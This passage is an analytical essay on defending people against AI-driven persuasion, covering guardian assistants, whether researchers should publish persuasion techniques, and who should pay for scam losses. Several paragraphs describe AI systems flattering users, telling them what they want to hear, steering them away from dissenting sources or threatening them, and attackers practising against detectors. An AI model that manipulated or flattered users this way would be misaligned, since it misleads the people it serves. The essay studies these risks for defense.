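In the longer run, the guard could become the most powerful persuader in a person's life. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) describes an assistant that gives correct answers whenever its user can check them. The user reasonably starts to trust it on questions they can't check, lets it summarize the news, and eventually finds it hard to switch to another product. Barnes estimated a 30% chance that such an assistant would become possible well before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called her numbers "very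 made-up".

The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will benefit from trusting a very capable AI, so the main question is whether they notice when some of its advice is wrong. A guard's mistakes are especially hard to notice because it advises people on whom to distrust. If it gradually turned its user against the friends and newspapers that disagreed with it, the user would trust few people who could point out its mistakes.

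Barnes nevertheless wanted people to have such tools early. She proposed personal filters for manipulative content and certification for truthful AI systems. She also suggested a browser tool that would rewrite text and video to keep the ideas but remove the charisma. She thought there was probably a "point of no return", after which those who controlled persuasive AI could take over any effort to certify honest systems. People who were using a truthful assistant by then would have some protection.

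Building a truthful assistant is harder than building a pleasing one, because companies can cheaply ask people whether an answer convinced them but need experts to check whether it was correct. Barnes warned that training on simple customer feedback would produce AI that tells people what they want to hear. A guard trained this way might learn not to criticize messages its user enjoys. One reader of her essay added that philosophy is particularly difficult, because people have little idea what makes a philosophical answer correct.

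Lukas Finnveden made similar proposals in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). He suggested laws against harmful persuasion and wanted to increase the chance that people get excellent help from AI in working out what is true. In *What's important in AI for epistemics* (2024), he expected AI companies and governments to have a big advantage in building AI that gives such help, because they have access to the best models. He wanted to show them early how useful good AI advice could be, partly because their decisions matter so much.

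This would help those organizations make better decisions but would do little for a citizen worried about being manipulated by one of them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone willing to spend enough on computing will eventually be able to build strong tools quickly. If so, people will have plenty of capable guards to choose from, and the difficulty will be knowing which to trust.

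### Choosing a design

A guard can warn people about messages, block them or replace them with summaries. The trials tested only warnings. The table compares what happens when each design goes wrong.

| Design | If the guard wrongly suspects an honest message | If an attacker controls the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The user can still read it, but may reject good advice | The attacker can add false warnings and reassurances |
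| Block | The user never sees it | The attacker can choose which messages the user sees |
| Summarize | The user may see a weakened version | The attacker can rewrite everything the user reads |

Warnings are the safest choice in both cases because the user can compare them with the original message. Summaries could remove emotional pressure, as Barnes hoped, but they hide the evidence a user would need to catch the guard's mistakes. Blocking makes most sense for messages that almost nobody wants, such as spam.

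A guard can run on the user's own device or on a company's computers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want it to run on the user's device because it has to read everything, and 82% of people in a survey they cite considered their chatbot conversations sensitive. A company that collected these conversations could also learn which users are easiest to steer. The researchers' prototype, however, sent conversations to a computer they ran.

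A guard that runs on the user's own computer may be nearly as effective as one run by a company. In the simulations, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough for an ordinary laptop, had one of the best balances between protection and false alarms of any warden. But attackers can download the same model and practice against it in private. A company that runs the guard itself can notice repeated attempts and correct a flaw for all its users at once.

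People could also use guards from several companies. The AI Watchdog detector missed about 13% of the scripted manipulations and raised false alarms on about 23% of the other messages. If a warning from either of two equally good detectors were enough, and their errors were independent, they would miss about 2% of the manipulations, but false alarms would rise to 40%. If both had to agree, false alarms would fall to 5%, but they would miss 24% of the manipulations. Real detectors share some of their errors, so either arrangement would help less than this.

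People can limit the damage from a bad guard, whatever its design, by letting it add checks but never cancel them. An assistant listening to the Arup video call might have warned the employee that something was wrong. If the scammers had fooled the assistant too, a required callback would still have stopped the payment. With that callback in place, the guard would be outside the trusted computing base for payments. A voter has no similar check that would settle whether an AI is misleading her about a candidate, so if she relies on a guard, it has to be right.

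## Deciding whether to publish persuasion techniques

Wachowiak and colleagues published their warden's instructions, which helped both researchers who want to improve the warden and manipulators who want to get past it. Anyone who discovers an effective way to influence people faces a similar choice about how much to reveal. Computer security researchers have argued about this for decades, and many follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure.

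### How software researchers disclose a flaw

A researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a deadline. The maker writes a patch, then publishes it with a description of the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, normally allows 90 days. The curl project released a corrected version eleven days after Jay Satiro reported a flaw.

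The private period keeps most attackers from learning about the flaw before anyone can fix it. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, because the researcher will publish even if no patch is ready.

The case for openness is that secrecy protects software poorly. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who compared open-source software with a minefield. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of them can fix them. An army has little to learn from outsiders about where it buried its mines, so it keeps their locations secret.

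### Rescorla's doubt

Eric Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* questioned whether this work reduced attacks. He imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in a popular program. If she reports it, attackers learn about it from the announcement and break into machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. *C*<sub>pub</sub> is the cost of those break-ins.

If she says nothing, perhaps nobody will ever find the flaw again, and it will do no harm. But there is some probability, *p*<sub>r</sub>, that a criminal finds it. He and his associates then use it secretly, at a cost of *C*<sub>priv</sub>, until someone notices and the maker announces it after all. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

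$$p_r\,(C_{priv}+C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

To justify reporting the flaw, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 80% if the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, or 50% if they would do equal damage. Rescorla thought the chance was probably much lower. His data were consistent with people finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, as they would if the supply were almost endless. With so many flaws, two people would seldom find the same one, and fixing one would hardly make the program safer.

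Christopher Cramer (2004) objected on a security mailing list that Rescorla had set the chance of rediscovery too low. On another list, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that in his experience, people tended to find the same flaws. Rescorla (2004) replied to Simon that the question was open and needed more study. Rediscovery may have become more likely since then, because attackers and defenders can now search the same code with the same AI models.

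Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, collected better data on the supply of flaws by following the operating system OpenBSD through fifteen versions and seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% had been there from the start. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws were becoming less frequent, as they should if the supply were running out. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both had become more secure.

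These results are fairly good evidence against Rescorla's claim about quality, at least for two carefully maintained programs, though people may also report fewer old flaws because they have stopped looking for them. The results are weaker evidence about attacks, which neither count of flaws measures.

For persuasion, Rescorla's doubt is harder to answer. OpenBSD improved because its developers removed reported flaws, but people who learn about a weakness in human judgment still have it. The cost of publication, *C*<sub>pub</sub>, therefore doesn't shrink over time as it does when owners install a software patch. But the cost of secret use could also be higher. Rescorla cites an estimate that a secret software flaw leaks after about a month, often because an attacker breaks into a watchful person's machine. A manipulated voter may never notice anything, so a secret persuasion technique could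 keep working for years. Since both costs may be higher for persuasion, the formula alone can't determine whether to publish.

### Whether attackers would find the technique anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework breaks the question of whether to publish into parts. They developed it after OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would hold back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, and release them in stages. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them complained that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too freely from computer security, where a month's delay is sensible if someone can write a patch in that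 time.

Their framework starts with what attackers would know without the publication. Some techniques are easy to discover. Anyone who experiments with a chatbot for an afternoon might try telling it to use plenty of facts. The tool that Hackenburg and colleagues built in 2025 to pick the most persuasive reply is harder to reproduce, because they trained it on 56,283 conversations. In their later contest with expert humans, they paid participants £12 an hour, and a conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. At that rate and length, an attacker would have to pay participants about £158,000 for the same number of conversations. A government could easily afford this, but most scammers could not.

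Publication therefore matters most to attackers of middling skill, who can use a technique but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should consider all potential attackers, including the many with fewer resources than hostile governments, so it isn't enough to point out, as researchers sometimes do, that those governments already have such techniques. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasons this way, all of them will publish. They say researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do.

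Attackers also have to understand a publication and apply it. In 2020 this kept out many people who couldn't program, but it is a weaker barrier now that they can give a paper to an AI system and ask it to write the code. Attackers can also use techniques meant for defense. For example, they could rehearse manipulation on simulated users.

### Whether defenders can act on it

Publishing a persuasion technique helps defenders only if they didn't already know about it and can act on it. A researcher who finds a software flaw can report it to whoever makes or maintains the program. Nobody maintains human judgment, so a researcher who discovers that people believe fast talkers has no one to notify and no fix to wait for before publishing.

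If a researcher finds an instruction that makes a popular chatbot threaten its users, she can report it privately to the chatbot's maker, which can retrain the model before she publishes. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure, except that the company patches the attacker's tool instead of the victim. It fails if the attacker has downloaded a model to their own computer, because no company can correct that copy. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small downloadable model as persuasive as an earlier GPT-4o.

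Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a flaw lies in a system's foundations or near its surface. In their example, criminals committed fraud by using AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. Recognizing people by their voices, like trusting familiar faces, is too useful to give up over an occasional fraud. They compare such problems with a flaw in door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple and completely effective remedy he knew was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

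A remedy also has to reach the people who need it, which is slow if each of them has to be taught. Platforms could limit an AI's speed and message length for all their users at once. In the contest with expert humans, those limits cut the AI's effect on opinions by about 30%.

But even a remedy like this might not offset an increase in attacks. If every platform adopted the limits, but publication increased the number of persuasive conversations by more than about 43%, the total effect on opinions would be larger than before. This rough calculation assumes that attackers already had the technique, and publication would look worse if they didn't.

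Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their conclusion seems right for ready-made persuasion techniques, but less convincing for findings about how persuasion works, which attackers can't use directly and which may suggest defenses. Their framework deliberately leaves out the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories.

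### What defenders have gained from publication

Teachers who haven't heard of a technique can't inoculate people against it, people who build filters need examples of it, and regulators need evidence before they restrict anything. Voters also need to know what AI can do if they are to have a say in how companies use it.

Published research has already led to at least one test of a defense. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) builds on 2025 findings about persuasive AI and reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they learn that it is meant to persuade them. About 96% of the chatbot's claims passed the study's accuracy check, so the warning worked where fact-checking would have found little to correct. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, simply labeling a message as AI-generated hasn't been shown to help. Without such experiments, a regulator might have required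 the less useful "AI-generated" label.

Publication also lets other people find mistakes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes a note that its researchers changed some results after they themselves discovered an error in how they had filtered the data. Outsiders can catch other errors only if they have the data. They can't check the secret Reddit experiment for mistakes, because its researchers decided not to publish.

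### What persuasion researchers have released

Hackenburg and colleagues published the code, replication materials and full prompts for their 2025 study of political persuasion, and explained how they trained the tool for choosing replies. They also warn that people with little computing power could use such methods to promote radical ideologies or stir up unrest in a rival country. Anyone who wanted to do this could learn much of the method from what they published.

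Hackenburg and colleagues again released their code and exact prompts for the contest with expert humans, along with enough data to reproduce every reported result. But they shared only 24 of their nearly 19,000 conversations because the UK AI Security Institute was concerned about personal data and misuse.

This is a reasonable compromise, although outsiders can't read the conversations to check whether the software counted the factual claims correctly. They can still recalculate the link between persuasion and the number of claims.

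*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Its authors shared their methods and said they aimed to release their data so that others could test more models for manipulation. Participants were more likely to change their beliefs when the AI disparaged outsiders, and less likely to when it appealed to fear or guilt. This could help teachers choose which techniques to explain, but also help propagandists choose which to drop. The findings are tentative, because they are correlations and the authors didn't correct for having tested many of them.

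### A different rule for each level of detail

These choices are easier if researchers decide separately whether to publish each part of a study. Rescorla cites earlier research on software in which break-ins stayed fairly rare while only a description of a flaw was public, then rose dramatically once someone released a tool for exploiting it. If persuasion is similar, most of the danger comes from the details that save an attacker work.

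| What researchers could release | What it gives an attacker | A sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| The existence and size of an effect | A reason to try | Publish |
| The general mechanism | A direction to search in | Publish, after warning companies that can act |
| Tested prompts | Instructions ready to use | Publish if they add little to an obvious request |
| Conversations marked with their effects | Material for training a persuader | Allow supervised access |
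| Trained weights | A working persuader | Withhold, but let others test the model |

The finding that a persuasive effect exists is the easiest to justify publishing. An attacker who reads that AI beat champion debaters still has to work out how it was done, and probably already suspected that AI could be persuasive. The public and regulators may have had no idea, and they need to know about the danger before they can respond to it.

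A general mechanism helps attackers more. Even a disappointing result can save them money. For example, if they learn that tailoring adds little, they can avoid buying personal data. But defenders often need the mechanism to design a remedy, as with the limits on message length. Where a platform or AI company could make such a change, researchers can give it a few months' notice before publishing. They should set the publication date in advance, since a company that profits from long conversations might otherwise keep asking for more time.

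Whether to publish a prompt depends mainly on how much it adds to what an attacker would write without help. The most persuasive prompt in the 2025 study told models to use facts, a fairly obvious idea. Keeping it secret would have achieved little and made the experiment harder to repeat.

In the 2026 manipulation experiments, telling the AI to use manipulative methods raised the share of its replies that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3% in discussions of public policy. But the tests detected no greater change in participants' beliefs or actions than when the AI was only given a goal to argue for, so publishing that prompt would help a political manipulator very little. In the health experiment, the manipulative prompt made more people switch their preference between two supplements, so the argument for withholding it is stronger there. If an automated search found a prompt that worked far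 better than anything a person would think of, that prompt should stay private.

Conversations labeled with their effects on participants' beliefs are more dangerous to publish than prompts because an attacker can train a new model on them. They are also what other scientists most need to check the research. An institute could let outside researchers run their analyses on its own computers and take away only aggregate results, which would also protect participants' privacy.

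Trained weights do the most to help attackers who can't afford to train a model, and nobody can recall them after release. The best argument for sharing them comes from the University of Washington researchers who built Grover, a model for writing fake news. They reasoned that defenders could study Grover and use it to recognize such articles. At first they gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email, but several months later they released it to everyone.

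Grover was less useful for defense than this suggests. When its makers removed the fake articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many new examples. An attacker with both the model and the detector could filter articles the same way. Defenders can get much of the benefit of publication by testing a persuasive model through a service that limits and records its use, as long as the owner gives critics access.

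A temporary restriction on publishing a persuasion technique can also easily become permanent. A software maker publishes a flaw once the patch is ready, but a persuasion technique may never have a patch. Knowledge of how to persuade people would then stay with governments and AI companies, which can run their own experiments and might want to use the results. Researchers who withhold a technique could set a date for an outside panel to reconsider the decision, and meanwhile publish at least a general description so that people know what is being withheld.

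## Assigning the cost of protecting people

Researchers who publish a persuasion technique, and companies that could have limited its use, seldom bear the losses from the manipulation that follows. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Externalities explain many computer security failures that appear to be technical.

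### When those who could prevent a loss don't bear it

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that systems tend to fail when the people who could protect them don't suffer from the failure. His main example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually faced widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security.

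A comparison of countries can't rule out other differences between their banks. But the European banks clearly had enough money for security, which makes it more likely that they lacked a reason to spend it well.

People also neglect security when the harm falls on strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that someone might pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* compares the owner of an insecure computer to someone who burns coal and doesn't pay for the pollution. A person who passes on a false rumor without checking it is in much the same position, since most of the harm falls on the friends who believe it.

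### The weakest member, the strongest, or everyone together

Who should bear a cost depends on how people's efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases, using a city's walls as an example. If everyone works on one wall, its strength may depend on their total effort. If the wall varies in height, attackers climb over the lowest part, so safety depends on whoever did the least. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on whoever did the most.

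Suppose Ann and Ben share a server. Without maintenance, it has a 40% chance of failing, and each hour of maintenance halves that chance. An hour costs either of them $30, and a failure would cost Ann $1,000 and Ben $250. Ann's third hour would save her $50 on average and her fourth only $25, so she stops at three. Ben's first hour would save him $50 and his second $25, so on his own he would stop at one.

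| What safety depends on | What they do if each decides alone | Chance of failure | What would be best for the two together | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours | Ann 3 hours, Ben none | 5% | 4 hours in total | 2.5% |
| Whoever works more | Ann 3 hours, Ben none | 5% | One of them works 4 hours | 2.5% |
| Whoever works less | 1 hour each | 20% | 3 hours each | 5% |

In the first two cases, Ben relies on Ann's work. In the third, Ann has no reason to work longer than Ben, because her extra hours would achieve nothing.

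If Ann had to pay for Ben's losses as well as her own, she would work the fourth hour in the first two cases. This doesn't work in the third case, because Ann would have no reason to do her share if Ben had to compensate her for every failure. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule there. A court sets a standard, such as three hours each, and anyone who falls short pays for the other's losses.

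The safety of a household with a joint bank account depends on its weakest member if a scammer needs to fool only one person. If everyone asks the relative who knows most about scams before paying, its safety depends on that relative instead. Both apply to a company, where an intruder can get in through one employee's click, but a single report can protect everybody. Requiring a callback to confirm requests makes the company depend less on its weakest employee.

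An electorate is closest to the total effort case, because the result depends on how many voters an attacker misleads. Each voter has little personal reason to be careful. Suppose an hour of checking claims takes $15 worth of a voter's time, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. If she counts only her own benefit, the hour is worthwhile only if the right result is worth at least $150 million to her. For 100 million people who share the benefit, the hour is worthwhile if the right result is worth just $1.50 to each of them.

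Many people check claims anyway, out of interest or duty. But candidates, donors and activists, who have the most to gain from an election, mostly correct the other side's falsehoods.

### When ignoring advice is reasonable

Telling everyone to be more careful puts the cost of protection on users, and they may be right to refuse it. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. That was less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Checking web addresses for fakes for one minute a day would take each person 365 minutes a year. For all 180 million adults, that time would be worth $15.9 billion at twice the minimum wage.

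Counting victims' lost time doesn't change the result much. If 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and each spends ten hours recovering, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year. Checking for a minute a day would waste about 164 times as much time as phishing does. Banks also refunded most victims, so users had even less to gain from the advice.

Herley objected that experts counted the benefits of security advice while treating users' time as free. He didn't claim that the advice was useless. His conclusion depends on low estimates of losses, and losses have since grown. The FBI recorded about $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, or roughly $78 for each American adult. At twice the 2009 minimum wage, $78 is worth about 53 seconds of a user's time each day for a year. If a minute of daily care prevented every loss, which no advice does, the savings would now almost equal the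 value of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the common advice to check what an AI says. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and takes two minutes to check each answer would spend 243 hours a year checking. If 1% of the answers contain a serious mistake, the user spends 200 minutes for every mistake found, which is worth about $48 at Herley's higher wage. Checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than that. Checking makes sense for a drug dose or a contract, but not for most questions.

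A chatbot's maker can post a notice that users should check everything, at almost no cost. Few people will follow it, so its main effect may be to make mistakes look like the user's fault.

### What scam advertising earns

A company may even profit from the attacks it could prevent. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (the story is reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. It also estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud.

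Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for their ads. A 95% threshold makes sense if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. That ratio might be reasonable for Meta, which loses a customer whether the advertiser it bans is honest or fraudulent. Someone about to lose their savings to a fraudulent advertiser would set the threshold much lower.

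Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the ads with the highest legal risk. Even a billion-dollar fine every year would have taken only a seventh of that revenue. In early 2025, according to Reuters, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue.

Meta replied that the documents gave a distorted picture. It called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying the estimate included many legitimate ads, but didn't provide a corrected figure. It also said the 0.15% was not a hard limit and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

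Meta's record in its Chinese advertising business suggests that the company could have done more. In the second half of 2024, a special team reduced scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of that business's revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had not ordered the shutdown.

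### Making banks pay for scams

Governments have started to move these losses to companies. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into making a domestic payment. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

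Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that losses were about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Firms refunded 65% of the money lost, up from 54%.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* emphasizes a higher figure, 97%, for claims the rule covers, which exclude payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges, among others. The announcement also credits the policy with nearly 35,000 fewer scams. This may be a misreading of Frontier's report, which gives about 35,000 as the monthly number of scam payments after the change, down from about 40,000.

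All firms came under the rule at once, so there was no control group. The best evidence that it worked comes from differences between receiving firms, which had generally paid nothing toward refunds before. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by 23% at most. Unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average anyway, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large reductions. Firms also told Frontier Economics that the prospect of paying refunds had led them to strengthen their controls.

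Critics had predicted that refunds would make customers careless. The evaluation found no evidence of this, but only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and people can't become careless because of a protection they haven't heard of.

The financial benefit is uncertain. The policy costs firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But losses from international scams rose by £39 million. If the policy caused the entire rise by driving scammers abroad, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after allowing for scams that victims had not yet reported. Frontier still expects a benefit because fraud would probably have grown without the policy, but it couldn't measure by how much.

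Splitting refunds also weakens each firm's incentive to prevent fraud. If the receiving bank could prevent £100 of fraud by spending £60, it would save only £50 in refunds. Its incentive is still much stronger than when it paid nothing.

### Rules that depend on who was at fault

Other governments have divided the responsibility differently.

| Scheme | Who may have to pay | When they have to pay |
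|---|---|---|
| Britain, in force since October 2024 | The sending and receiving payment firms | In most cases where a scammer deceives a customer into making a domestic payment |
| Singapore, in force since December 2024 | The bank, then the phone company | When phishing leads to a payment the customer didn't authorize, and the company failed in a listed duty |
| Australia, law passed in February 2025 | Banks, phone companies and digital platforms, once the government designates them | When they failed in their duties to prevent, detect or respond to scams |
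| European Union, agreed by negotiators in November 2025 | The bank, which may recover the money from a platform | When a scammer posed as the customer's bank; the platform pays if it knew about the fraudulent content and left it up |

Under Singapore's scheme, the bank pays the whole loss if it failed in a duty, such as making customers wait 12 hours after activating a new security token. If the bank met its duties, the phone company pays if it failed in one of its own, such as filtering text messages with known malicious links. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

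Singapore's rule is close to Varian's negligence rule, and it suits a problem in which several companies each have to do their part. But a company that has met its listed duties has no financial reason to do more when scammers invent something new, whereas a British bank does, because it has to refund nearly every victim. The British rule therefore seems better suited to attacks that change quickly, and Singapore's to enforcing basic precautions that everyone already knows about.

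Neither scheme makes social media platforms refund victims, although Meta's staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States. Meta's staff also estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about scam messages. Australia's law and the EU's agreement go further than the two schemes. A company that has to pay for fraudulent content it knew about has more reason to read users' reports.

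The refund rule would not have helped Arup even if the fraud had taken place in Britain, because it covers only individuals, charities and very small businesses. Large companies have to bear such losses themselves, which at least gives them a reason to require callbacks.

### Harm without an invoice

A fraud victim can prove a loss with a bank statement. Suppose an AI assistant misleads 50,000 voters into supporting a candidate, who then wins narrowly. None of them has lost money, and many may be pleased with the result. The harm falls on everyone governed by the winner, including people who never used the assistant. An experiment might show that the assistant changes votes on average, but a court couldn't tell which people would have voted differently without it.

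Unlike victims of spam and fraud, these victims also make no payment that a bank could block or delay. But a campaign may have paid the assistant's maker to favor its candidate, and governments can require companies to disclose such payments. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to show who paid for them. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply, so honest campaigns also lost a way to reach voters.

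Liability works better when manipulation harms an identifiable person. In May 2025 a US federal judge let a mother continue most of her lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its characters. The company argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech, but the judge did not accept this at that stage. Cases like this could make companies pay for the delusions and dependence that Steinhardt worries about. They offer little to manipulated voters, because each voter's loss is too small and uncertain to sue over.

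### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, doesn't require a victim to sue. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that manipulate people when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
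- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't escape it just by denying that it meant to change anyone's behavior. A chatbot that used invented evidence to talk people out of necessary medical treatment could well meet all four conditions.

The ban is much harder to apply to an assistant that tells a voter only facts that count against one candidate. A regulator would have to show that selecting facts was a manipulative technique, that it impaired her judgment, that she would otherwise have voted differently, and that the result was significantly harmful. To show the harm, the regulator would almost have to decide which candidate should have won. It is also debatable whether "purposefully" covers a model that learned to flatter users during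 training without anyone planning it.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company of Meta's size, 7% would be about $11 billion, which is more than its riskiest scam ads earned in a year. But if a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of paying, the expected fine is about $1.1 billion. A ban whose violations are hard to prove therefore needs much larger fines or better evidence to have the same effect.

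### Paying for evaluators and defenses

Independent evaluators could provide that evidence, but it matters who pays them. Anderson describes how the US government used to evaluate security products it intended to rely on. Under a later international scheme, the Common Criteria, manufacturers paid commercial laboratories to evaluate their products, and could shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. In the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson was involved in, the results were never satisfactory. A certificate could even hurt users, because a court might be less willing to let them examine a certified product when something went wrong.

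Letting each developer set its own thresholds for manipulation creates the same incentive, and letting AI companies choose their own evaluators would too. A public body could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers.

Testing would be cheap compared with the possible harm. In the contest between AI and expert humans, each conversation cost about £2.80 in participants' pay. At that rate, a test with 2,000 people, half of them in a control group, would cost at most £5,600 in pay and would normally detect a five-point shift in opinion. Testing ten models four times a year would cost about £224,000, plus staff. No single user would pay for this, because everyone else would benefit without paying.

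Buyers of guardian assistants also need independent tests. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which half of the used cars in a market are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. If people can't tell a good guardian assistant from a bad one, companies that spend more to make a good one may likewise be unable to recover the cost.

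Governments could fund guards directly or pay for research that any company can use. Users would have reason to distrust a guard that a government controls, so it is safer to fund several independent groups and publish their test results.

### How such powers can silence honest speech

A government with the power to punish manipulation can use it against critics by labeling them manipulators. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods and manipulation lets ministers order people to publish corrections. The government sent its first order to Brad Bowyer, a member of an opposition party, over a Facebook post about state investment funds. People can appeal to the courts, but an order normally takes effect before the appeal is decided.

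Democracies with strong courts have had similar trouble. In 2010 the US congressman Steve Driehaus used an Ohio law against false campaign statements to challenge a group that planned billboards accusing him of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Whether the accusation was true depended on how one read a complicated health care law. The billboards' owner refused to display the message after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action. Federal courts struck down the Ohio law, but not until long after the election.

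Governments can reduce this danger by regulating how AI systems are built and sold instead of what people may say. They could require a company to disclose who pays for its assistant's recommendations and to give evaluators access, and forbid it to pass off the assistant as a human. Like Gmail's rules for bulk senders, these rules work without anyone judging what is true. They would not stop an openly partisan assistant from misleading people who choose to use it, but the law doesn't stop partisan newspapers from misleading their readers either.
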